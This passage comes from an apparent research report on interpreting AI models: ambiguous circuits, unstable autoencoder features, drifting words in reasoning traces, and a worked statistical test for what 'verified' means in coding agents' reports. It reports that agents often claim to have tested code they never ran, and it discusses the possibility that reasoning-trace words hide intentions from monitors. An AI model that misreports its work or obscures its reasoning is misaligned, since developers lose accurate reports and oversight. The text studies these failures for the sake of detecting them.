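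The main list of numbers that passes from layer to layer has no such step, so the rotation works there if the researcher makes a matching change to everything that reads from the list or adds to it. But many models rescale each number separately before a layer reads the list, which also blocks the rotation unless the researcher first merges the scaling into the next weights.

A rotation turns the directions of all features together and keeps the angles between them the same, so it is more like a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius than like the proof's exchange of a rabbit for a cat. It is a problem only for someone who assigns meanings to single numbers in a list that can rotate. In some places, such as where a model copies information from one token to another, any reversible matrix *A* can replace *R*, because *WA*⁻¹*Ah* = *Wh*. This can change the angles too, so two features that look similar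 in one version of the network may look unrelated in another.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in many ways. This one might work out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combine the results, or it might check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

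The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that do the task with everything else removed, and found 85 that did it perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activity. They found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in all.

One neuron can have two readings if it is inactive when both inputs are 0, half active when one of them is 1, and fully active when both are 1. It computes "at least one" if the researcher counts half activity as "on", and "both" otherwise. Some of the ambiguity may therefore come from forcing a yes-or-no label onto a neuron that counts how many inputs are 1.

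Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry the intermediate results. They tested each candidate by intervention, giving the neurons the values they would have had for a different input and checking that the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This is the more worrying result, because researchers usually turn to interventions when correlations fit several readings.

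Larger networks allowed more readings. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates. Language models might likewise have fewer readings because they use the same neurons for many tasks, but nobody can list all their circuits to check. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

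### Features that depend on the random start

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only these starting numbers. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the directions that detect the features and once using the directions that rebuild the model's activity. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1 each time.

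For Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, the two autoencoders had 131,000 features each and shared 30% of them. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, while its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation, so someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have missed it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model uses. In the same way, two languages can divide the blues differently without either being wrong. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable features than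 the newer one.

Part of the instability comes from too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as that one but shared only 2% of its features with it. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. Too little data can't be the whole explanation, because Paulo and Belrose found instability in Pythia autoencoders trained on 8 billion tokens.

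According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and co-authors also found that unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small regions of the space that reappear from run to run. If so, autoencoders from different runs recover the same regions but use different axes within them, much as in the rotation example.

Even autoencoders with identical feature directions can disagree about which features are active. Take the directions *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8). There are two ways to build the activity (1.6, 0.8) from two of them:

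- 1.6 *d*₁ + 0.8 *d*₂
- 1 *d*₁ + 1 *d*₃

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some sets of directions, any autoencoder has an equally accurate alternative that sometimes activates different features.

They also showed how to avoid this. Write *D* for the matrix of feature directions and *z* for a list of feature strengths. The requirement is that

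(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

for some small δ, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list. In the example, subtracting the first set of strengths from the second gives *z* = (−0.6, −0.8, 1). Its squared length is 2, but *Dz* is zero, so the requirement fails. When it holds for the combinations of features that actually occur, and those combinations are varied enough, the active features are nearly unique.

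Nelson and colleagues' modified autoencoders came close to meeting the requirement. Their results were more consistent from run to run than those of standard autoencoders, and they reconstructed the activity more accurately. Lewis's advice works well here, because adding a constraint removed much of the ambiguity. But agreement between runs is only a first step towards finding the model's own concepts, because two runs of the same method can make the same mistake.

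### Four kinds of failure

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false findings in research on neural networks and distinguishes four kinds of failure. The examples in the table come from the experiments above and the earlier work on probes.

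| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The answer changes with the data, settings or random start | An autoencoder trained on too few tokens |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly | A yes-or-no label for a neuron that counts |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The circuits for XOR |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another | Treating what a probe can read as what the model uses |

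A comparison with random networks catches many failures of the last kind. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activity of the language model BERT. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but their performance did not differ significantly at any layer from that of probes trained on copies of BERT with random weights. These random copies still pass on some information about the words.

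Non-identifiability is harder to fix. It often arises because a network can do the same thing in two ways. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. If a researcher switches off one neuron, the other still produces the same output. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" therefore both pass the usual test of a circuit. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

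Different interventions can show which explanation is right. With the input at 0, the researcher sets A to 1 and the output becomes 1, which would not happen if the network used only B. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that it uses only A. The network must therefore use both, so the original problem was a lack of evidence. In a large network, however, the researcher may not know which intervention to try.

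### How analysts' choices change the explanation

Two analysts can also get different explanations from the same tool by choosing different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "Ann and Tom left the bar, and Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Ann". Mahale varied seven settings that differ between published methods, such as how to switch off part of the model and how to score the result. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the task and how much of the model is involved.

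Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the work in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Fixing the scoring method, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. The explanations contained information, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same explanation.

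*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests a defence. Its experiments varied the input sentences for a single task and found that circuits with different parts carried out the same computation. Mahale's circuits do not seem to be equivalent in this way, because whether one circuit completed a sentence correctly barely predicted whether another would. But about a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right only about half the time, so many of the conflicting explanations were bad ones. Mahale's study gives strong reason to distrust a single published circuit, at least for this model and task, but weaker reason to think that the good explanations conflict.

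### Living with several readings

Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could treat explanations of a network the same way and ask only whether they help predict and control it.

This is reasonable as long as the explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions about new data. Suppose that "lying" and "writing fiction" both fit a feature on every passage tested so far. Anyone who wants to use the feature to monitor a model needs to know which is right, and testing it on a few lies outside fiction would probably show which.

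Another reply is that a correct explanation exists and researchers should set stricter requirements for candidate explanations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to match a model's activity layer by layer, not just its outputs. This requirement would rule out the explanation that a sorting network looks for duplicates. It would not obviously help researchers choose between "at least one" and "both" as labels for the half-active neuron, because the two labels describe the same activity.

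Sun and Toneva test whether two models work in the same way without first explaining how either works. On a task like the one with Ann and Tom, the average score was 0.73 between GPT-2 models, 0.92 between Pythia models, and 0.13 between models from different families. This agrees with earlier studies by hand, which had found one method in the Pythia models and another in GPT-2. Quine's linguist could similarly tell that two sentences had the same stimulus meaning before she could translate either.

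Sun and Toneva, though, made variants of a model by altering the parts that those earlier studies had found unimportant for the task. Mahale's results suggest that different settings might have picked out different parts. The comparison avoids the problem of naming the method, but it still requires someone to find a circuit first.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

Most of these problems involve a lack of evidence. Internal activity distinguished sorting from looking for duplicates, a better intervention revealed both pathways, and more data made features more reproducible. The readings of the XOR network are harder to classify. They all passed the researchers' tests, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't help us choose between them, but a stricter standard might.

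*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Quine's stronger claim. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's intermediate results. They usually allow only linear maps, which take weighted sums. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. Roughly, if the activity still distinguishes every input, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. Quine's defenders similarly saved the rabbit-part translation by giving "white gavagai" a special meaning. More interventions of the same kind don't help, because the proof covers them too.

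Allowing only simple maps makes the test informative again, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how simple they must be. A partial answer is to compare a map with the network's later layers, which can use only what their own weights can extract. A map far more powerful than those layers may find things the network could never use. This comparison would exclude the most extreme maps but leave some choice among moderately complicated ones. If the remaining maps give equally good but conflicting readings, Lewis's answer for Karl would also apply to the model, and its meanings would be indeterminate to that extent.

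## Words that change meaning during training

Unlike internal features, the words in a reasoning trace start with ordinary English meanings. When a model begins to use one of them differently, a researcher is much like a linguist who knows an older stage of a language and is trying to read a later one.

The clearest case is still OpenAI's o3, which came to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in its traces for whatever might be checking its work. OpenAI's researchers followed the change by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. They measured what each word referred to as well as how often it occurred, because a word can become more common without changing its meaning. Finding these words took long manual reading, but "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" are easier to spot because they appear where they make no sense.

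"Redwood" went from meaning one organisation to meaning a family of related things, a change historical linguists call broadening. The British English word "hoover" broadened in the same way and now means any vacuum cleaner. In the tests examined, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

### A measure of drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask which kinds of training let a model's language move away from human usage. They define the drift of a model π as an average over prompts *x* of this quantity:

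Σ *P*(*t*|*x*) ln( *P*(*t*|*x*) / π(*t*|*x*) )

Here *t* is a complete text, consisting of the trace and the answer. *P* is the probability that a person would write it, and π is the probability that the model would. The formula, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much less likely the model is than a person to write each text, and averages this over all the texts people might write, giving more weight to those they write often. The drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do.

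Suppose people express a certain thought in only two ways, with "grader" 90% of the time and "watchers" 10% of the time.

| Model's probability of "grader" | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1.76 |
| One in a million | 12.1 |

There is no upper limit, because the ratio keeps growing as the model's probability shrinks.

This measures wording, not meaning. A harmless habit of style counts as drift, while a new sense counts only if it changes which texts the model writes. The measure also gives little weight to gibberish. If a model writes like a person half the time and produces nonsense the other half, every human text is half as likely as before, so the drift is only ln 2, or 0.69. A low figure therefore doesn't guarantee readable traces. Sullivan and Koller use the measure for proofs, but nobody can calculate it for a real model, since that would require the probability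 of everything a person might write.

### Why rewarding answers sets no limit

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable reward. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. What counts is the total probability of the right answer *y*, added up over every trace *z* that might precede it:

π(*y*|*x*) = Σ π(*z*|*x*) π(*y*|*x*,*z*)

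Two traces that lead to the right answer equally reliably earn the same reward. The proof that drift has no limit relies on this. It uses a second model that answers every question correctly, but always after writing the trace that people would be least likely to write. A mixture of the two models behaves like the original with probability 1/(*n* + 1) and like the second model otherwise. At *n* = 9, it behaves like the original 10% of the time and like the second model the other 90%. As *n* increases, the reward never falls, but human-like traces become so rare that the drift passes any limit.

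Training on written examples is different because the model has to predict the traces as well as the answers. If it stopped giving probability to traces like those in the examples, its predictions would get worse. The examples are a fixed distance from human usage, so the model's drift from human usage is also limited. That limit could be enormous, though, and examples full of odd language would teach odd language. The two theorems concern only how far each method allows a model to drift, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular model trained on examples may drift further than one trained on rewards.

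Their third theorem is that, for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't keep traces readable without giving up some performance on the hardest tasks.

High drift doesn't imply that traces have become harder to read, because the definition counts answers as well as traces. Suppose people always write the same clear trace for a question but get the answer right only 90% of the time. A model that writes the same trace and errs once in a million attempts has a drift of 1.06, although its trace is just as readable. The figure grows without limit as the model's errors become rarer. Sullivan and Koller recognize that answers alone can produce this effect, but they argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept the human traces but gave correct answers would have to be using those traces in a new sense. But the model could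 instead write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce, which would count as drift even though anyone who reads English could follow it.

There is some direct evidence that making reasoning traces more readable lowers performance. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its traces. When the developers trained its successor, R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance in their comparisons. The theorem doesn't show how large such losses have to be.

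### Three small models

To test the first two theorems, Sullivan and Koller trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on primary-school maths problems. Each run trained one model either with rewards for correct answers or on written solutions. They repeated each of the six combinations with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

Since they couldn't calculate drift, they measured how well other models could follow the traces. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through, and asked three other small models to guess its final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second test, the guesses came from runs of the same model, trained by the same method from other seeds.

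The table gives the readability of reward-trained traces minus that of example-trained traces, summed up over the cut-off points. A negative number means the reward-trained model's traces were harder to follow.

| Readers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Other runs trained the same way | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave the same pattern. Reward training therefore made Llama's and Gemma's traces harder for outside models and sister runs to interpret. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run changed differently, so a monitor trained on the same tasks might be unable to interpret the model it monitors.

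The paper attributes the exception to what Qwen could already do before this training. Qwen solved about 61% of the problems when either its first or its last answer could count, and it mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma solved 8% and 3%, and had to learn how to do the task. This explanation is plausible, but Qwen was the only model that stayed readable, and it differs from the other two in many other ways.

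The readability score also depends on things other than language. A trace that reaches its result late is harder to guess from its first 70% than one that reaches it early, even if both are in plain English. Runs trained on the same written solutions will resemble one another, so comparing sister runs partly measures how much imitation makes models alike. Sullivan and Koller used only one dataset and small models, and they say their traces never became as illegible as some from leading models.

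The sample traces are mostly readable but slightly off. In one problem, John adopts a dog and a groomer charges $100, less a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", and ended with the correct $70 for the grooming. Sullivan and Koller take this as a change in what the phrase refers to. It might instead be careless wording for what John pays on the dog's behalf. A near miss, such as the same problem with a price for the dog itself, would help to decide between these explanations. A model that used the phrase for grooming would still call the $100 the cost of the dog.

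In another trace, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron's 25, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". The trace about the dog has "$100 - $30 = $70", in the normal order, so the model doesn't always reverse the numbers around the minus sign. It may copy the order of the words in the problem, or always subtract the smaller number. Two examples can't show which, so a linguist would write a dozen more problems.

### Shorthand, filler or by-product

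o3's traces also contain stretches that nobody can read, with words such as "marinade", "vantage" and "illusions" repeated over and over. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, lists six possible causes and what each would lead one to expect.

| Possible cause | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Removing the words hurts performance a great deal |
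| Habits that happened to accompany success | Removing them makes little or no difference |
| A way of clearing the context for a fresh start | They come in long blocks, and removing them hurts somewhat |
| Deliberate hiding | They are more common where people may be checking |
| Random drift | Penalising them costs nothing |
| Conflict between learned routines | They appear mainly on unusual questions |

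The evidence does not fit well with the idea that o3 used words like "marinade" to hide something. The word was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in ordinary human text, but 6,943 times as frequent in its traces on alignment tests, where there was more reason to hide something.

At least some of the illegible text in models' reasoning traces came from faulty set-ups, which weakens the 2025 evidence that such text contributes to their performance. As Sullivan and Koller summarise it, Jose (2025) found illegible passages in the traces of leading models, and removing them considerably harmed performance. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment on DeepSeek's R1 and changed only the company that ran the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. Correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions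 where the original traces had been worst, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

Jose accepted that bad set-ups had contaminated the R1 results, but still thought that models got some use out of illegible text. These positions are compatible because illegible reasoning can be worse than clear reasoning and still better than none. The re-run compared illegible reasoning only with clear reasoning, while the removal test came closer to comparing it with none.

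Removal tests are hard to interpret. Deleting words that a model is used to seeing puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and its performance may fall for that reason alone. Words can also be meaningful even if removing them has little effect. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a study in which cutting half the reasoning steps barely affected performance, although those steps were in good English.

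A trace's usefulness also doesn't show that it means what it appears to mean. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used maths problems whose traces a program could check step by step. Invalid traces accompanied 31.6% of the correct answers to problems at a depth of 23. Yet training on clean traces substantially improved accuracy on problems unlike the training problems.

The filler hypothesis is that the odd words give the model more room to compute, whatever they mean. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, showed that this is possible. They made 13 leading models answer immediately, but placed a fixed sequence before the answer, such as a list of animal names or the digits of pi. The sequence was the same for every question, so it carried no information about them. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. Even filler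 may not be interchangeable, because the benefit varied with the task, the model and the kind of filler. For one model, the sequences that reduced accuracy most without worked examples increased it most after five or ten. The researchers supplied the filler themselves, so the results don't show that o3's repetitions help it in the same way.

Models can also learn real shorthand. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models new tokens with no meaning and trained them to reason in those alone. In the first stage, the model could use a written English solution when processing the new tokens, but could see only the question and the tokens when it wrote its answer. Anything useful in the English therefore had to pass through the tokens. The finished models used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens and did about as well as with ordinary reasoning traces.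 The new tokens were equally frequent at the start, but a few became very common and most became rare, as with words in human languages.

Ramji and colleagues set out to produce a compact language, but shorthand that appears without pressure to be compact often isn't. DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes abbreviates names in its traces, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish". Each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two, so abbreviating uses more tokens. The model is probably imitating how people take notes.

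Repetition is the best argument that some of the odd words do nothing. In one informal experiment, somebody gave o3 a string of words it often uses, beginning "marinade parted illusions overshadow", and asked it to work out what they meant. It counted letters, tried synonyms and tested a simple cipher. Partway through, it wrote a longer version of the phrase 14 times in a row. It then wrote "(lol)" and a reminder to think more simply, and went back to the puzzle, but it never connected the repetition with the phrase it was trying to explain. If the words belonged to a private language, one might expect the model to recognise them.

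This is weaker evidence than it looks. Speakers use many words they can't define, and Gemma could follow an invented word that meant using "like" a lot, yet it defined the word poorly. A model may also treat words in a user's message quite differently from the same words in its own trace. The experiment shows that asking o3 doesn't work, but it leaves open whether the words affect what o3 does next.

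The worst repetitions may be a by-product of later training. o3 went through safety training after it had learned to solve problems, and traces from before that stage contain far fewer of them. Those earlier traces already use words in new ways, such as "vantage of conversation" and "Myself" in place of "I", but a patient reader can follow most of the reasoning in OpenAI's examples. Rewards for correct answers may therefore have changed what some words meant, and later training may have added the empty words or made them more common.

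Most other models, including some that are more capable than o3, write much more readable reasoning traces, which suggests that odd language isn't necessary for good performance. But this is only weak evidence about whether those models would drift as o3 did if nobody interfered. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, some recent OpenAI models were scored during training by models that could see their reasoning traces, and the same had happened at Anthropic. Such scoring may have rewarded readable English unintentionally.

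The available measures of readability also don't detect changed meanings very well. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models partial traces from 12 reasoning models and had them finish the tasks. The traces of the best performers helped least, possibly because strong models leave out steps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on legibility but define it differently, and proposes a common score from 0 to 4 for whether a person could follow the reasoning. A trace with "scoreboard" in it could get the top score, because a reader would find it easy to follow despite misunderstanding it.

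### How a fieldworker would proceed

A fieldworker would study one word at a time, first collecting every use of it from every available checkpoint. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this for "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. They compared 120 models and checkpoints, treating samples from successive checkpoints as a historical record of the language.

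Models seem to pick up "wait" first from written reasoning traces, rather than through reinforcement learning as many people had assumed. In 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from a model without the word, it stayed almost absent, even though accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. Of 14 models trained on written reasoning traces, 13 picked it up. In the open model OLMo-3, use of the word rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens in the middle stage of training, when the developers added such traces to the data. Reinforcement learning then raised it to a peak of 17. A use that seems new may therefore come from the training data, so it makes sense to check there first.

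The next step is to sort the uses by sense, then group them by checkpoint. For "scoreboard", the categories might be a display in a game, a ranking of models, whatever is grading the answer, and unclear. The sorter shouldn't know which checkpoint a passage comes from, or she may see the trend she expects. Another language model could sort the passages much faster, but people need to label at least a sample, because Kou and colleagues found that model judges could reverse the trends in people's labels of whether a passage really revised anything.

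Sorting shows what a word seems to refer to. To find out what "wait" signals, Kou and colleagues used a minimal pair. They gave a model the first steps of a correct solution, and a copy with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" or a similar word appeared within the next two sentences. From the rate after an error (*H*) and the rate without one (*F*), they calculated

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

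*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the word distinguishes errors from correct steps better, and a lower *c* means that the model writes it more readily. Suppose the rates are 60% and 20% early in training, and 90% and 50% later. Then *d′* rises from 1.09 to 1.28 and *c* falls from 0.29 to −0.64. OLMo-3 changed in this direction, becoming better at detecting errors but also quicker to raise a false alarm. In the invented figures, "wait" is at first three times as likely after an error as without one, and later only 1.8 times. A single "wait" has become weaker evidence that something is wrong, although the model is better at noticing errors.

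Finally, the fieldworker replaces the word and checks whether the answer changes. If "scoreboard" has come to mean a grader, replacing it with "grader" should leave the answer the same.

| What "scoreboard" is | Replace with "grader" | Replace with an unrelated word | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word for a grader | Same answers | Different answers | Usually different |
| Shorthand with no plain equivalent | Different | Different | Different |
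| Filler | Same | Same | Worse |
| A by-product | Same | Same | Same |

These are expectations for a clean case. Replacing one filler word with another might also change the answers, since some kinds of filler work better than others. Any substitution may also disturb the model a little, so the researcher should replace some ordinary words in the same traces with synonyms and measure how much that alone changes the answers. The researcher also has to run each version many times, because a model's answers vary even when its trace stays the same.

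Sullivan and Koller ran a crude version of this test on their small models. They swapped each trace for one of similar length from a different problem and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. In one reward-trained Llama run, the probability fell by 0.69 on average, so the content of the traces clearly mattered, not just their length. But a trace from a different problem can actively mislead the model, and swapping the whole trace doesn't show whether any single word mattered.

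The timing of a substitution also matters. If the researcher waits until the trace is finished, the model may already have used the word and written the result in plain English two lines later. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) makes this point about paraphrasing, which is substitution applied to the whole text. Infrequent paraphrasing would destroy any hidden intermediate steps but preserve a conclusion that the model had already written out legibly. The researcher should therefore replace "scoreboard" as soon as it appears and let the model continue from there.

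The same work describes how developers trained a base model on a reasoning model's traces, in either the original wording or a paraphrase. Performance was similar, so the original wording apparently didn't help the base model. But the base model hadn't been through the training in which the words acquired their new uses. It might have learned no more from "scoreboard" than an English reader would, even if the reasoning model used the word in a quite specific sense.

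## A test procedure for one word, worked through with numbers

"Verified" in a coding agent's report is harder to check than "scoreboard" in a reasoning trace, because it looks ordinary. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, then reports what it did. A developer who reads "I fixed the date parser and verified the change" will probably assume that the agent ran a test and it passed. But the agent may write "verified" whenever it judges the code to be correct, even if it ran no test.

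Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and 69% overstated how well the task had gone. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes four reports that code worked or was verified, although its final version had never been run.

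These counts don't show what the agents meant, because a false claim to have tested the code would look the same as a true claim that used "verified" in an unusual sense. The procedure below combines several field practices to tell such cases apart. It is an illustration devised for this report, and all its data about "verified" are invented.

### Four kinds of situation

"Verified" could mean that a test was run and passed (reading A) or that the agent takes the code to be right (reading B). Either condition can be true or false whether or not the other is true, which gives four kinds of situation.

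| Situation | Word expected on A? | Word expected on B? |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed, code plainly right | Yes | Yes |
| Test passed, code doubtful | Yes | No |
| No test run, code plainly right | No | Yes |
| No test run, code doubtful | No | No |

The first and last rows can't separate the readings. The second could, but a passing test gives the agent a reason to trust the code, so it is hard to keep the code in doubt. The third row separates the readings more cleanly.

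The researcher builds such cases by preparing each task in matching versions. For example, the task might be to correct a misspelt word in an error message, with a test program that works in one version and isn't installed in the other. For the doubtful cases, she could use a date format whose documentation contradicts itself. The instructions shouldn't contain the word "verify", because the agent might just repeat it.

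"Test passed" has to refer to the final version of the code. In one case from *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The researcher also needs evidence that the agent takes the code to be right. She can have it do the same task many times and check whether its solutions agree, which is more reliable than asking how sure it is.

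### Twelve out of twenty

The predictions come from the first and last rows. Suppose the agent writes "verified" in 80% of its reports when both conditions hold, since it doesn't always mention a check, and in 10% when neither does. For untested code that is plainly right, A therefore predicts the word in 10% of reports, and B predicts it in 80%. The researcher runs 20 such tasks, and the word appears in 12 reports.

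Each report with the word is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely on B as on A. Each report without it is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely on A as on B. If the reports are independent, these numbers multiply:

8¹² / 4.5⁸ ≈ 68.7 billion / 168,000 ≈ 409,000

This is the likelihood ratio. The result is about 400,000 times as likely on B as on A.

A likelihood ratio only compares the two readings with each other, so B could still be wrong. In fact, neither reading fits well. The word appeared in 12 reports, or 60%, while B predicted 80%. If B were true, 12 or fewer uses would occur only about 3% of the time. A fits far worse, because if A were true, 12 or more uses would occur about once in 17 million attempts.

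One explanation is a mixture, in which the agent sometimes uses the word in one sense and sometimes in the other. If *m* is the share of reports in which it follows B, then

0.8*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*) = 0.6

and *m* is about 71%. Another explanation is a third meaning, such as "I looked at the code again after changing it". The agent's logs show whether it reopened the file. Suppose it did so in 13 of the 20 tasks.

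| | File reopened (13 tasks) | File not reopened (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of "verified" expected from the mixture | About 8 | About 4 |
| Uses found | 12 | 0 |

If reopening the file made no difference, a split this extreme would occur about once in 10,000 times. Such a split would be good evidence for the third meaning, but the researcher looked for a pattern after seeing the results. She should therefore repeat the test on new tasks and control whether the agent can reopen the file.

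The numbers are also consistent with an agent that means "tested" by "verified" but claims it falsely when it has run no test. Quine's advice for telling an odd meaning from an odd belief was to compare similar sentences without the word. If the agent also writes "all tests pass" when it has run none, the problem isn't specific to "verified". The researcher can also ask which command produced the result. An agent that uses the word in sense B should answer that it ran no test, while one that made a false claim might invent some output. She should ask neutrally, since an agent may back down when challenged, whatever it originally meant.

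The researcher can also check how the agent acts on the word by giving it its own report at the start of a new session and asking it to continue the work. If the agent runs the tests before building on the "verified" code, it apparently doesn't infer from the word that the tests have already passed.

### Why twenty prompts may not be twenty trials

The ratio of 400,000 depends on the reports being independent. Suppose the researcher had written only five tasks, each in four versions. An agent that writes "verified" after one version of the spelling task will probably write it after the other three, so those three reports add little evidence.

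*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes. If the answers within a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each answer counts separately. For *n* prompts in equal groups of *m*, a standard approximation for the effective number of observations is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group.

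| Correlation ρ | Effective observations | Likelihood ratio for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 409,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 | About 175 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |

In the last row, the agent used the word in three tasks out of five, and 8³/4.5² is about 25. B also no longer fits badly, because it predicts four tasks out of five, and three or fewer would happen about 26% of the time if B were correct. So the researcher would have no reason to look for a third meaning.

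Twenty different tasks therefore provide much more evidence than twenty paraphrases of a few tasks. Paraphrases are still useful for checking whether the result depends on the wording of one instruction.

### No misuse in sixty cases

Suppose a second agent does better, never writing "verified" in 60 independent tasks where no test was run. If its true rate of misuse is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. At a misuse rate of 5%, that chance is 0.046, so by the usual 95% standard the result rules out only rates above about 5%. An agent with that rate could still mislead its readers in about 50 of every 1,000 such reports.

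The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests for harmful output and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials. A clean result is still some evidence for a lower rate. By Kaur's formula, 60 clean cases are nearly five times as likely at a rate of 2.5% as at 5%.

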